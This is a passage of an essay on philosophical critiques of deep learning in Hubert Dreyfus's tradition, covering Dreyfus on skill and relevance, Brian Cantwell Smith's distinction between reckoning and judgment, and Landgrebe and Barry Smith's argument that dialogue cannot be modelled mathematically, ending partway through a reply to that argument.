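# Critiques of Deep Learning in the Tradition of Hubert Dreyfus, 2016–2026

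## Dreyfus's argument and the arrival of deep learning

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who spent much of his career arguing that digital computers, as the AI researchers of his day programmed them, would not reach human intelligence. He was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols that stand for facts. From about 2012 the field turned to deep learning, in which engineers fit a many-layered neural network to data instead of writing rules for the task, and many people concluded that his argument no longer applied. Since 2016 several philosophers have disputed that conclusion, arguing that deep learning will also fall short of general intelligence. Their reasons are similar to Dreyfus's, whether or not they cite him.

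People in this debate often confuse two pairs of terms. The first pair describes the range of tasks a machine can handle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the range of problems humans handle, about as well as they do, while narrow AI is built for, and competent in, a limited kind of task, such as playing chess. The second pair is about minds. "Strong AI", as the philosopher John Searle defined it in 1980, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. Weak AI only has to do what would take intelligence if a person did it. A machine could therefore be an AGI and still be weak AI, if it matched people across that range without understanding anything. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), defines the terms in roughly this way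 and adds that advances in narrow AI are not advances in AGI. This is a substantive claim rather than part of the definitions, and much of the later dispute is about it.

### The case against rules

Dreyfus came to the subject in 1964, when the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant. The leaders of its AI project thought his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", was nonsense and did not want it published. When RAND did release the report, Fjelland writes, it drew more requests than any other in the institute's history. Dreyfus then expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which attacked the view that intelligence is calculating with separate facts according to rules. He traced this view back to Plato and found its plainest statement in Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason was "nothing but reckoning".

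Dreyfus's case begins with skill. A learner driver follows rules, slowly and awkwardly, until the body takes over. Dreyfus denied that the experienced driver is still following the same rules, only faster and without noticing. A physicist can describe the driver's movements by laws, but that does not mean the laws help produce them. He asked the reader to imagine someone who waves a hand about at random and happens to touch something. To touch it again, the person needs no geometry, only the principle "Do that again", and Dreyfus thought that skills in general develop this way. Such knowledge, which a person has without being able to state it fully, is called tacit knowledge.

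He supported this description with a regress argument. If all intelligent behaviour follows rules, a person needs a second rule to recognise that a case falls under the first, a third to apply the second, and so on without end. People must therefore at some point act without following a rule.

Defenders of symbolic AI naturally replied that experts follow the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, answered with an account of skill that he owed to his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess counts material and checks control of the centre, while a grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. The fact that the grandmaster once followed rules is no evidence that he still does, just as learning with training wheels is no evidence that a cyclist now rides on invisible ones. This argument does not show that experts follow no unconscious rules, and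 Dreyfus admitted in the same pages that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible. He claimed that the research programme had no promising way forward.

Dreyfus also posed programmers a harder problem, which was how a program could tell which facts are relevant. He used the example of betting on a horse race, which his fellow philosopher Charles Taylor had elaborated. A program given each horse's age, jockey and past results may do well, possibly better than the average bettor. But if the jockey's mother died yesterday, a person who reads the obituary column sees that this bears on the race. No programmer would have filed the death under "betting", because the same fact bears on indefinitely many other matters. The program would never finish if it checked everything it holds about the jockey for some effect on the result, but if it rules out whole classes of facts beforehand to save time,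 it will sometimes rule out a relevant one.

On Dreyfus's account, the bettor avoids the dilemma because he starts with a general sense of what it is to strain to win and how the effort can fail, rather than with neutral facts. The death therefore strikes him as a threat to that effort. Dreyfus took this idea from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter things as equipment within a web of human purposes. Heidegger's example was a car's direction signal, which is a signal only among drivers, roads and traffic rules. The programmer cannot solve the problem by supplying the context as well, because recognising a context means picking out the facts that define it, and that takes a wider context. This continues until one reaches a way of living that people share and never had to recognise.

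Dreyfus thought people have such a sense of things, and computers lack it, because people have bodies. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who treated perception as something the body knows how to do. To feel silk as silk, one has to move the hand in a certain way and expect certain things; before that there is only a confused sensation. The perceiver keeps adjusting until he is coping with the object, a state Merleau-Ponty called "maximum grasp". What counts as coping depends on what he is trying to do, which depends on his needs. Dreyfus did not think a programmer could supply needs as a list of goals, because people often find out what they needed only when they get it. A man who falls in love did not previously need that particular woman, yet afterwards he sees himself as having lacked her all along.

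Fjelland sums up the conclusion by saying that computers are not in the world because they have "no body, no childhood and no cultural practice". This means that, although a computer sits in a room, nothing in the room is there for it as something to use or avoid.

Dreyfus's conclusion is narrower than the book's title suggests. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent out of parts sufficiently like human ones, but he denied that programming a digital computer could produce one.

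### What a neural network does differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. Most of the parameters are the weights in these sums. Fjelland explains that in a network that classifies images, one layer may separate light pixels from dark, the next may detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers may detect whole objects.

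Nobody sets the weights by hand. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and engineers have collected $N$ photographs with the right answer attached to each. These are the training data. Write $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on photograph $x_i$ when its parameters have the values $\theta$, and $y_i$ for the right answer. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how far the output is from the answer, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

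$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The computer works out how $L$ would change if each parameter moved a little, shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this a very large number of times. In symbols, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples. A network could achieve a low loss on the training photographs by memorising them, but the aim is to predict correctly on new inputs, so engineers keep some photographs back and test on those. They train large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, with the same procedure. The input is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the piece of text that comes next. Further training to follow instructions usually comes after.

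No one training a deep network to recognize cats has to write down what a cat looks like. Most people could not do so; they know cats from examples, and now a machine could too. If the trouble with symbolic AI was that know-how cannot be put into rules, deep learning offered a way to get something like know-how into a computer without them.

Dreyfus partly agreed. He recalled that when neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart felt like Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who climbs out of a manhole holding a red flag just as the revolutionaries come past. For years critics had asked them what could produce intelligence if symbols and rules did not. Their best suggestion, that the brain might store holograms of past situations, had convinced nobody, and neural networks were a much better answer.

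In 1972 Dreyfus had spent a couple of pages on the idea that a programmer might build in a baby's reflexes and let the machine learn from there. He objected that no AI work at the time was attempting this, and that learning only hides the problem. Either the learner responds to fixed features, in which case it never acquires an adult's flexible sense of context, or it already interprets facts in light of a context, which is the ability that needed explaining. This argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it depends on there being only two options, so a machine that passed gradually from one to the other would refute it.

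The brothers later made a better objection, because they identified where networks would go wrong. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, pointed out that any set of examples is open to more than one generalisation. They recounted what they call a legend about an army project to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, and then failed completely on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks. In a sense it had made no mistake, since its classification matched every example in the original set. The brothers concluded that a network would share the human sense of similarity only if it also shared the brain's size, architecture and initial connections,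 as well as human socialisation.

Whether or not the story is true, the failure it describes is real. Engineers now call its cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also argued more generally that two networks that start from different parameters can agree on all the training cases and differ completely on new ones, so there is little reason to trust either. This may have been a fair description of the small networks of 1992, but it was a poor forecast. Networks now routinely do well on new cases that resemble their training data, and two networks that each label 95% of the same new photographs correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. The question of how networks behave on cases unlike their training data remains.

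### AlphaGo and the textbook's retort

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, came to symbolize the change in 2016 when it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a five-game match in Seoul. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it worked by evaluating enormous numbers of positions according to criteria its programmers had written, so a follower of Dreyfus could dismiss the result. Go is different because expert players often rely on intuition and can say of a good position only that it has "good shape". According to Fjelland, AlphaGo trained first on 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. Fjelland defends Dreyfus, but he grants that the program showed computers can handle tacit knowledge, at least of a restricted kind.

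AlphaGo's success seriously damaged the argument from skill as people had usually understood it, but did much less damage to the argument from relevance. The rules of Go determine before play begins what can matter, excluding such things as the weight of the stones or a death in the opponent's family. Dreyfus had made much the same point about chess in 1972, contrasting it with ordinary life, where nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

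In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Fjelland quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's suggestion, from the 2016 edition of their widely used AI textbook, that Dreyfus should have called his book "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do". First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had made a similar point long before in the scathing *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that Dreyfus's analysis would matter to robotics only if computers had to conform to simple models, and they did not. Dreyfus thanked Papert, among other critical readers, in the acknowledgments of the 1972 book.

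Russell and Norvig's retort applies to more than the title. Dreyfus's argument that a computer can have no background sense of a situation relied on the premise that it must take up each piece of information "explicitly or not at all". This fairly described the programs he had studied, but it is not true of a trained network, where the effect of any one example is spread thinly over a vast number of weights. His forecasts have also held up poorly. He wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that would type out whatever a person said to it, and that further progress was unlikely. Telephones now do this routinely.

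But a network that learns from data to sort photographs still has no needs or upbringing, and the retort doesn't settle whether a machine requires them to judge what matters in an open situation. Later critics have taken up this question, some drawing on Dreyfus more directly than others. In 2019 Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, distinguished reckoning, which computers do superbly, from judgment, which he thinks they lack. He reached this position, which is similar to Dreyfus's, through John Haugeland, the philosopher who nicknamed symbolic AI "Good Old-Fashioned AI" and who had read Dreyfus's book before publication. Fjelland explicitly revived Dreyfus's argument in 2020, including its appeal to tacit knowledge. Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith based their 2022 critique on the mathematics of complex systems.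 They mention Dreyfus only in passing, but Fjelland places them in Dreyfus's tradition and thinks they show that Dreyfus was basically right.

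## 2019: Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith took three degrees at MIT, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and later held a chair in "Artificial Intelligence and the Human" at the University of Toronto. From the 1990s until his death in 2025, he studied what it takes for a system to find objects in the world at all. He gave a lecture called *Reckoning and Judgment* in 2017 and reused its title as the subtitle of a short book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He states his thesis in the first sentence of the introduction, which is that neither deep learning nor any other approach yet proposed will lead to genuine intelligence.

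Cantwell Smith used "reckoning" for calculation over representations, however powerful, by a system with no commitment to what they represent. He used "judgment" for deliberate thought that is accountable to the world and rests on ethical commitment. He did not mean "reckoning" as an insult. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, he called it a kind of intelligence at which computers excel, and in the book he predicted that computing and AI would matter about as much as the Scientific Revolution. He used the history of AI to examine what reckoning leaves out.

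### A world not yet divided into objects

The designers of a program that reasons with symbols must decide beforehand what kinds of object the symbols can stand for, which properties these objects can have and which relations can hold between them. Philosophers call such an inventory an ontology. Cantwell Smith argues that the designers of symbolic AI, which he calls AI's first wave, mistakenly thought the world came with an ontology already made. They took the world to consist of separate, well-defined things of roughly everyday size, each with definite properties and unambiguous relations to the rest. Elliott Hauser reports in a review for *Information & Culture* that Cantwell Smith traces this picture to Descartes and to some forms of philosophical realism.

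Smith's main illustration is the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. Paul Taylor's London Review of Books essay, *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, describes the two pictures Smith compares: a map, on which every island has a clear outline, and an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. Anyone can count the islands on the map, but in the photograph it is hard to tell where an island stops, and the count depends on how big an outcrop has to be to qualify. Logic works well on clearly separated objects like those on the map, but early AI researchers had no general method for extracting such objects from a scene like the photograph, so they mostly defined them by hand.

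Taylor, who works on medical computing, notes that one standard terminology for medical records files arteries under soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means whatever isn't bone. This makes a bulge in the aorta a soft-tissue disorder, which Taylor says may be logically correct but feels out of place. He also describes Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down all of common sense in computable form. To record that Martin Luther burned a papal bull, its builders had to separate the social event, which Luther's followers attended, from the combustion, which destroyed a document, and then deal with papal authority as well. After more than a thousand person-years, Cyc held over 24 million facts but had not brought the hoped-for advance in machine understanding.

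Hauser gives a cruder example of how such systems go wrong. A program might recommend treating a kidney infection by placing the kidney in boiling water, since that would kill the infection. Programmers can add a rule against boiling patients, but they will have to write another rule by hand for the next absurd recommendation.

Dreyfus had asked how a program could pick out the relevant facts from all those it holds. Cantwell Smith's complaint starts a step earlier, because somebody has to divide up the world before a program can hold any such facts. He also insists that the difficulty lies in the world and is not peculiar to human experience. He holds that reality exceeds every way of dividing it up, and that this is a "blunt metaphysical fact about the world", a phrase Lucy Keer quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a 2022 post on her blog drossbucket.

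The record of symbolic AI fits this diagnosis fairly well, because it did better in domains where the objects come ready-made. Its programs could prove theorems in geometry and play passable chess but could not recognise a picture of a cat, as Joshua Schrier (2021) notes in his review for *Philosophy Now*.

### What deep learning gets right

A network that classifies images receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. No single number indicates a cat, and the network's output depends on a very large number of weak correlations among them, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as an ear. Cantwell Smith calls detail of this kind subconceptual, and he credits deep learning, the leading method of AI's second wave, with showing how much of it there is. According to Slice of MIT's introduction to his webinar, *The Implications of Second-Wave AI and Deep Learning*,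 he thought these systems shed light on the underlying nature of the world.

The inference is that if a method that keeps the fine detail succeeds where a method that discards it failed, the detail was there and it mattered. A rival explanation is that, as Taylor points out, digital data piled up over forty years and processing became very cheap, and networks are the method best able to use both. The two explanations are compatible. Cheap computing explains when networks became practical, but not why Cyc gained so little from the same decades of faster machines. That was probably because people had to do the dividing, entry by entry.

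But a method's success shows that it suits the task, which is not enough to support a metaphysical conclusion. An opponent could say that the cat was a definite object all along and the pixels were only poor evidence of it, just as a blurred photograph of a coin is poor evidence of the coin's sharp edge. Georgian Bay supports Cantwell Smith's view better than cats do.

His praise also doesn't extend to the network's output. A network may preserve a great deal of nuance through its layers, but its designers may then reduce the result to one tag or one credit score. Hauser reports that Cantwell Smith calls this conceptual collapse and thinks it repeats symbolic AI's mistake at the last step. It may also do more harm, because institutions act on these outputs every day, often automatically, whereas nobody followed a computer's advice to boil a kidney. Cantwell Smith also has doubts about explainable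 AI, the effort to make systems give reasons for their outputs, because an explanation in ordinary words has to force the detail back into a few concepts, which is where he thinks the damage happens.

The tags also come from outside the network. Leif Weatherby wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the first network to become famous for recognizing cats learned from pictures labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In his reading, a network's way of dividing the world is stuck between a human source and an algorithm. He thought Cantwell Smith's book was by far the most compelling philosophical account of the new AI.

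### Registration and the patient behind the record

Cantwell Smith uses "registration" to mean taking the world as consisting of certain objects, properties and relations. A mapmaker who draws eleven islands registers a bay in one way. A ship's pilot, who worries about rock a metre below the surface, registers it differently, but both are describing rock that is really there. Cantwell Smith calls taking the world to consist of discrete objects "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, 2026).

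Suppose a 67-year-old man tells a clinic nurse that something has been sitting on his chest since breakfast. She types "chest pain, sudden onset" and ticks the box for smokers. She has registered him by picking out a symptom, a time and a habit from everything going on in the room. A colleague might have recorded breathlessness or anxiety instead. A diagnostic program takes her entries and returns a list of illnesses with probabilities.

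Taylor describes one such program, an app from Babylon Health that asked patients about their symptoms. He reports that family doctors gleefully circulated its mistakes, such as telling a 67-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain that he probably had gastritis, but adds that it wasn't clear whether the app made more mistakes than people should tolerate. The error rate doesn't matter to Cantwell Smith's argument, because a program that gave the right answer would have the same relation to the man.

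The program's advice depends only on the record, so two patients with the same record get the same advice. If the clerk has attached another man's file to this appointment, the advice is about the other man, and nothing inside the program corresponds to the mix-up. A doctor who reads only the file will go wrong too, but she knows that the file is about somebody. If the man in front of her has a scar where the file records no surgery, she doubts the file and asks him his name.

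Cantwell Smith gives the example of someone who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. His concern is that the computer cannot distinguish a particular object from whatever happens to fit the description "the stick in the drive". At the moment of copying, there may be no physical difference for it to detect.

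A programmer could have the computer check the stick's serial number first. That would defeat this trickster, but the computer would then just have a longer description, which a cloned stick would also fit. A clone would fool a person too, so being fooled doesn't distinguish the person from the computer. But the person meant one particular stick, and when she hears about the swap, she says she was wrong about which stick it was. Cantwell Smith thinks people can do this because a network of social practices holds them to things they are no longer in contact with. He thinks representation exists for that purpose. Keer, borrowing a phrase from Cantwell Smith's earlier work, says representation operates in the "middle distance", neither tied to the immediate situation nor cut off from it.

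The example also explains why Cantwell Smith was not satisfied with the movement in cognitive science that treats thinking as embodied, embedded, extended and enacted, and that had taken up some of Dreyfus's themes. Researchers in that movement wanted AI to interact directly with its surroundings, which he thought important but insufficient. A computer could hardly be in closer contact with anything than with a stick in its own drive, yet it has no hold on the stick. If he's right, fitting the diagnostic program with a camera and a stethoscope would add entries to $r$ without closing the gap.

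Cantwell Smith's argument may seem to count against human judgment too. A doctor's eyes and ears also give her only more evidence about the patient, and it isn't obvious that she has anything beyond a long series of observations and a readiness to revise her view. He would have to say that the difference between her and a machine lies entirely in this readiness, meaning that she treats all the observations as being about one man, who could differ from what any of them suggest. Whether a machine could have that readiness depends on what it consists of, and he lists conditions for it.

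### What judgment requires

Cantwell Smith defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and adds that it must suit the situation. The definition rests on several requirements, which apply to the clinic as follows.

1. The system must be directed at the world and not only at representations of it. When the doctor wonders whether the diagnosis is right, she is wondering about the man in the chair, and the file is one of the things that help her find out.
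2. It must tell appearance from reality and, when its representation and the world disagree, give way to the world. Cantwell Smith calls this deference.
3. Something must be at stake for it. A wrong diagnosis is bad for the patient, and the doctor has to mind.
4. It must answer for its mistakes. Schrier connects this with stakes, since in ethics and in law a person needs some stake in the outcome to be accountable for a decision.

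He also asks that the system distinguish the actual from the merely possible and the impossible, and that it see itself as a knower that can be right or wrong.

Smith argues that to take an object to be an object, a system has to distinguish it from representations of it. To do that, the system has to treat a representation as something that can be wrong. And for there to be right and wrong from the system's own point of view, he says, "that difference must matter, to it". In the computers people have built, the representations matter to their users, but nothing matters to the computers. The computers therefore reckon, and people supply the judgment when they read the output.

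The contentious step in Smith's argument is the one from making errors to caring about them. In a sense, training already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because it lowers the loss between the network's outputs and the correct labels. If that is enough for the difference to matter to the network, deep learning already meets Smith's condition and his argument fails.

Cantwell Smith could reply that the label is itself a representation supplied by a person, so training only brings one representation into line with another. If the labels are wrong, the network learns the mistakes. This fairly describes a cat classifier, but it is less convincing for AlphaGo, which improved by winning and losing games. His better reply is that the loss matters to the engineers who chose it, and that nothing goes badly for the network if it stays high. The argument then depends on what it means for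 things to go badly for a system, and for that he relies on Haugeland.

### Giving a damn

In a 1979 paper on understanding natural language, John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers don't give a damn. Cantwell Smith dedicated his book to Haugeland and quotes the phrase. Tim Crane's 2020 review of the book in the *Times Literary Supplement* was titled *Computers don't give a damn*.

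Cantwell Smith takes from the remark a claim about knowledge, though it sounds like a complaint that computers have no feelings. He holds that caring whether one's representations are true is part of what makes them about anything. He therefore refuses to separate reason from passion. A good courtroom judge is dispassionate about the parties but cares a great deal about getting the case right, and he thinks thought in general is like that.

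Schrier illustrates the point with a dinner. A program can label some pixels "cat". Refusing the label because the cat would then become the main course is a further step, and refusing while knowing, and caring, that this may offend the host or leave people hungry is another. He reports that for Cantwell Smith every living creature has some commitment to the world, because a creature that is badly mistaken about its surroundings is in trouble. Schrier concludes that machines may lack a body to suffer the consequences rather than the intelligence to decide. This makes Cantwell Smith sound very like Dreyfus, who held that things matter to people because people have bodies and needs. But a body gives even a bacterium something to lose, and bacteria do not deliberate, so having something to lose is at most one ingredient of judgment.

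Cantwell Smith's account of judgment involves an ethical commitment that goes well beyond needs. In a review for the *Oxonian Review*, excerpted on the blog enowning (2020), Maya Krishnan places him in the tradition of Dreyfus and Haugeland, who tried to separate Heidegger's insights from his vocabulary. She observes that he adds ethical content whose origin in Heidegger's texts "is not obvious". A hungry animal cares whether there is food, but someone with judgment, as he describes it, is bound by how things are even when the truth is useless or harmful to her. The need to survive doesn't obviously produce that kind of commitment, and he says little about what does, except to point to the long history of cultures that have cultivated it.

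### How much he claims

Cantwell Smith leaves open whether machines could ever judge. His opening thesis covers current AI and "any proposals yet advanced", and he later says that no approach to AI, "nor any I see on the horizon", has begun to address what constructing or developing judgment would involve. Schrier reports that Cantwell Smith is sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and says several times that his arguments do not exclude a genuinely intelligent AI. He even wrote that people would soon need to learn to live with synthetic intelligent creatures. On this question he is about as cautious as Dreyfus was in 1992 and much more cautious than Landgrebe and Barry Smith would be in 2022.

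According to Schrier, Cantwell Smith holds without qualification that more data or computing power cannot turn the reckoning of existing methods into judgment. The claim also covers the large language models that came later, since they are products of deep learning.

Cantwell Smith is confident partly because nobody was working on the problem. That is a weak reason, because deep learning has shown that a system can develop abilities that nobody specified. Evolution also produced creatures with judgment without a designer. He could return to the point about stakes and answer that evolution worked from the start on organisms that could die, whereas a training run has nothing comparable.

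It is also unclear how much the thesis implies about AGI. "Genuine intelligence" in Cantwell Smith's sense is a stricter standard than AGI, because a machine could in principle do everything people do and still not care whether any of it was true. If judgment is only a matter of how a system relates to the world, his argument gives no reason to expect the machine to fail at any task. But he did expect failures. He wrote that reckoning systems are astonishingly powerful in some respects and fall "spectacularly short" in others, and he thought people cope with situations nobody had prepared them for by registering the world afresh. On that reading, the thesis is partly a forecast that evidence can count against.

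Cantwell Smith wrote that he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment. He was also terrified that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect nothing more from one another.

### Whether people meet the standard

Most reviewers were friendly. Karamjit Gill (2020) reviewed the book for *AI & Society*. T. D. Wilson (2019), in *Information Research*, doubted that the book's central point would surprise anyone. He illustrated the point with the six deaths reported by then in crashes of self-driving cars, some of which he thought human judgment could have prevented. The crashes are poor evidence for Cantwell Smith's distinction, because human drivers also cause fatal crashes, and a car that crashed less often than they do would still have nothing at stake.

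The same difficulty affects the argument more widely, because people often lack judgment. Hauser wishes Cantwell Smith had discussed this, and points out that people were racist and sexist long before anyone found racism and sexism in algorithms. If human judgment is the remedy for bad classification, it matters whose judgment is used. Hauser also raises a problem about deference. A credit score helps create the situation it purports to describe, so a person who defers to the world may increasingly be deferring to the output of algorithms.

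Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, develops the objection furthest. She finds Cantwell Smith's conception of judgment highly idealised and suspects that people redefine intelligence to exclude whatever machines have just learned to do. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, she writes, people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but they dismissed calculation as mindless once machines could do it. She adds that Cantwell Smith never defends his conception against less demanding ones. Utilitarians, for example, think the right act is the one with the best consequences. For them, acting well means solving a maximisation problem, and a machine without any commitment to the world might do that better than a person.

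Cantwell Smith has a good answer to the objection about shifting definitions. He likens judgment to what the ancient Greeks called phronesis, or practical wisdom, so he did not invent the standard to keep machines out. He answers the complaint that people fall short of this standard by saying that human thinking should aspire to it. Pamuk reports a further reply, that people who deplore the state of public debate show that they haven't forgotten the norm, but she does not find this reassuring.

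Smith could answer more fully by distinguishing two senses of "judgment." One is the capacity to take an object to be an object and to know that one's picture of it may be mistaken. The other is the virtue people find missing in someone they say lacks judgment. Nearly every adult has the capacity. Others can confront a bigot with the person he has misjudged and blame him if he refuses to look, but blaming the diagnostic program would be pointless. Widespread bad judgment therefore does not show that people are in the same position as current machines.

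This division defends the philosophical claim but somewhat weakens the practical one. A patient wants a doctor who uses her judgment well, and having the capacity for judgment does not ensure that. Pamuk argues that deciding which tasks to hand over requires comparing how often people and machines go wrong and how bad their errors are, and that removing the human might sometimes be better, even where the decision seems to call for judgment. Cantwell Smith also does not say how to tell the tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. His rule is that people should use systems that aren't genuinely intelligent only if they are ready to take responsibility for every registration scheme, inferential step and piece of data involved. A hospital can accept liability for a network's advice, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer for each step inside a network with billions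 of weights. If the rule requires that, it forbids most of what people now do with deep learning.

### Whether behaviour could show it

Wilson quotes a passage in which Cantwell Smith says he would expect systems with full judgment to "go to bat for the truth", reject what is false and balk at what is impossible, "and know the difference". Most of this describes behaviour. Engineers can train a system to contradict false statements and refuse impossible requests, and chatbots now do both, though unevenly. If such behaviour is enough for judgment, then reckoning might achieve judgment by degrees. If it isn't, then no test could show that a machine has judgment.

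He can reply that people already don't attribute commitments on the basis of isolated behaviour. When a parrot says "I promise", nobody holds it to that, because people know what parrots are like and how this one learned the words. With a machine, too, the evidence includes how its makers trained it and whether anything can go well or badly for it, as well as what it does. Behaviour can also count decisively against a system, as it did in 2019, when systems made mistakes that nobody who cared about the outcome would make.

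This defence would be stronger if Smith had said more exactly what caring consists of. Hauser credits him with showing how to determine whether a system is capable of judgment. But several of Smith's requirements use words such as "matter" and "care", which an investigator would need explained before examining a machine. After a close reading, Keer could not tell whether the account was a sketch of a specific mechanism or a placeholder for some future theory.

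In a comment under her review, David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed that its key observation was that nobody clearly understands what actually caring about the world could mean, and that AI systems entirely lack it. He thought this was right and important. But people who don't know what caring is are in a poor position to be certain that a given machine doesn't care. Cantwell Smith's denial was safe for the systems that existed in 2019. For a machine that no longer made their mistakes, it would depend on the claim that nothing is at stake for the machine, and he gave no independent way to check that.

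## 2019–2021: the argument that machines cannot hold a conversation

In *There is no general AI* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that no computer will ever hold a conversation the way people do, and that the obstacle is mathematical. Their claim was about what machines can do, whereas Cantwell Smith thought a machine could perform impressively and still not care whether its output was true. They posted the paper in June and revised it later that year as *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. It builds on *Making AI Meaningful Again*, a companion paper about the limits of machine learning, which they posted in January 2019 and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published in 2021.

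The argument has four lines:

1. There can be no mathematical model of human dialogue.
2. So there can be no computer program that implements such a model.
3. A machine must master dialogue to have AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Searle by denying that a computer could imitate conversation perfectly. Searle allowed that it might, and denied only that it would understand anything. The step from the first line to the second relies on a principle they credit to Alan Turing, that people can program only what they can describe mathematically. They have relied on this principle ever since, and in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they applied it to the whole brain. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. They still call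 AGI impossible in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

The third line depends on what AGI means. Landgrebe and Smith mean a machine with the "general experiential understanding of its environments that humans possess", a phrase they take from the AI writer Luke Muehlhauser. This is a stricter standard than handling the problems people handle. They think such a machine must be able to hold a conversation because people express their intellect mainly through language, and because a general machine would often have to work with people.

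They also describe what would convince them. The machine would have to talk with a person for any length of time, taking the initiative as well as answering, without the person making the special effort people make for machines. It would also have to speak aloud and see the person, since a facial expression can make condolences sound cynical. In the June version they expected a test of four to six hours, which they give as the usual length of an interrogation session with one officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Blind people could not meet the requirement of sight, so the criteria are sufficient but not necessary evidence of conversational ability. A machine that conversed well only in writing would fail them, but it would still be a problem for the first line of the argument.

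Landgrebe and Smith defend that first claim by arguing that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that its variety is inexhaustible, and that people leave much of what they mean unsaid.

### Why dialogue fits no known model

Landgrebe and Smith recognise two ways of modelling something that unfolds in time. One is differential equations, which describe how quantities change, such as how heat spreads from a source. They work when a few variables affect one another in a regular way. A conversation involves far too many variables for anyone to write the equations down.

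A stochastic process model gives probabilities for what happens next. To keep the mathematics manageable, such models usually assume the process is simple in certain ways. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin every second and steps left or right depending on the result. This walk, with $X_t$ as the walker's position after $t$ seconds, has three convenient properties.

The first is the Markov property: once the present position is known, the earlier path adds nothing to a prediction of the next one.

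$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

The second is independent increments. An increment is the change over an interval of time, $X_{t+s} - X_s$. The walker's movement over the next minute does not depend on anything that happened before it. The third is stationary increments. The odds of moving a given distance depend only on the length of the interval, so they are the same for a minute at noon as for a minute at midnight. If the steps become very small and frequent, the walk turns into Brownian motion, which economists use to model share prices. Landgrebe and Smith say these models fail even for share prices whenever people's collective decisions depart from the trend.

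(In the June version they list stationarity of the process itself as a condition of Brownian motion. That is a slip. The walker tends to end up further from the start as time passes, so the distribution of positions keeps changing, and only the increments are stationary.)

Conversation has none of the three properties. Landgrebe and Smith imagine Mary and Jack talking. In the seventh round, a remark of Mary's makes Jack think of something from the third, which reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. He answers with that experience in mind, so his reply makes sense to him but surprises her. Her last remark alone did not determine his reply, so the Markov property fails if that remark counts as the present state. The increments are not independent, because what Jack says depends on what came before. They are not stationary either, because the same question can be small talk at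 the start of an evening and an accusation an hour later.

Landgrebe and Smith's best example is the length of a pause in conversation. The right length is different at a remembrance dinner than at a cocktail party, and it also depends on the mood, the other person's social standing, what the two speakers have said to each other before, and whether one of them is looking at a phone. They find it inconceivable that anyone could build a mathematical model to compute it.

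Probably nobody could write that formula. But nobody could write one for recognising a cat either, and trained networks recognise cats. Landgrebe and Smith have a reply, which is that neural networks are themselves a kind of stochastic model and so need the same assumptions. This is the weakest step in the argument. A language model gives a probability to a text of $n$ words by predicting each word from all the words before it:

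$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This equation holds for any probability distribution over texts. It does not assume that the past is irrelevant or that the odds stay the same over time. Real systems can take in only a limited amount of earlier text, but a remark from the third round is well within that limit.

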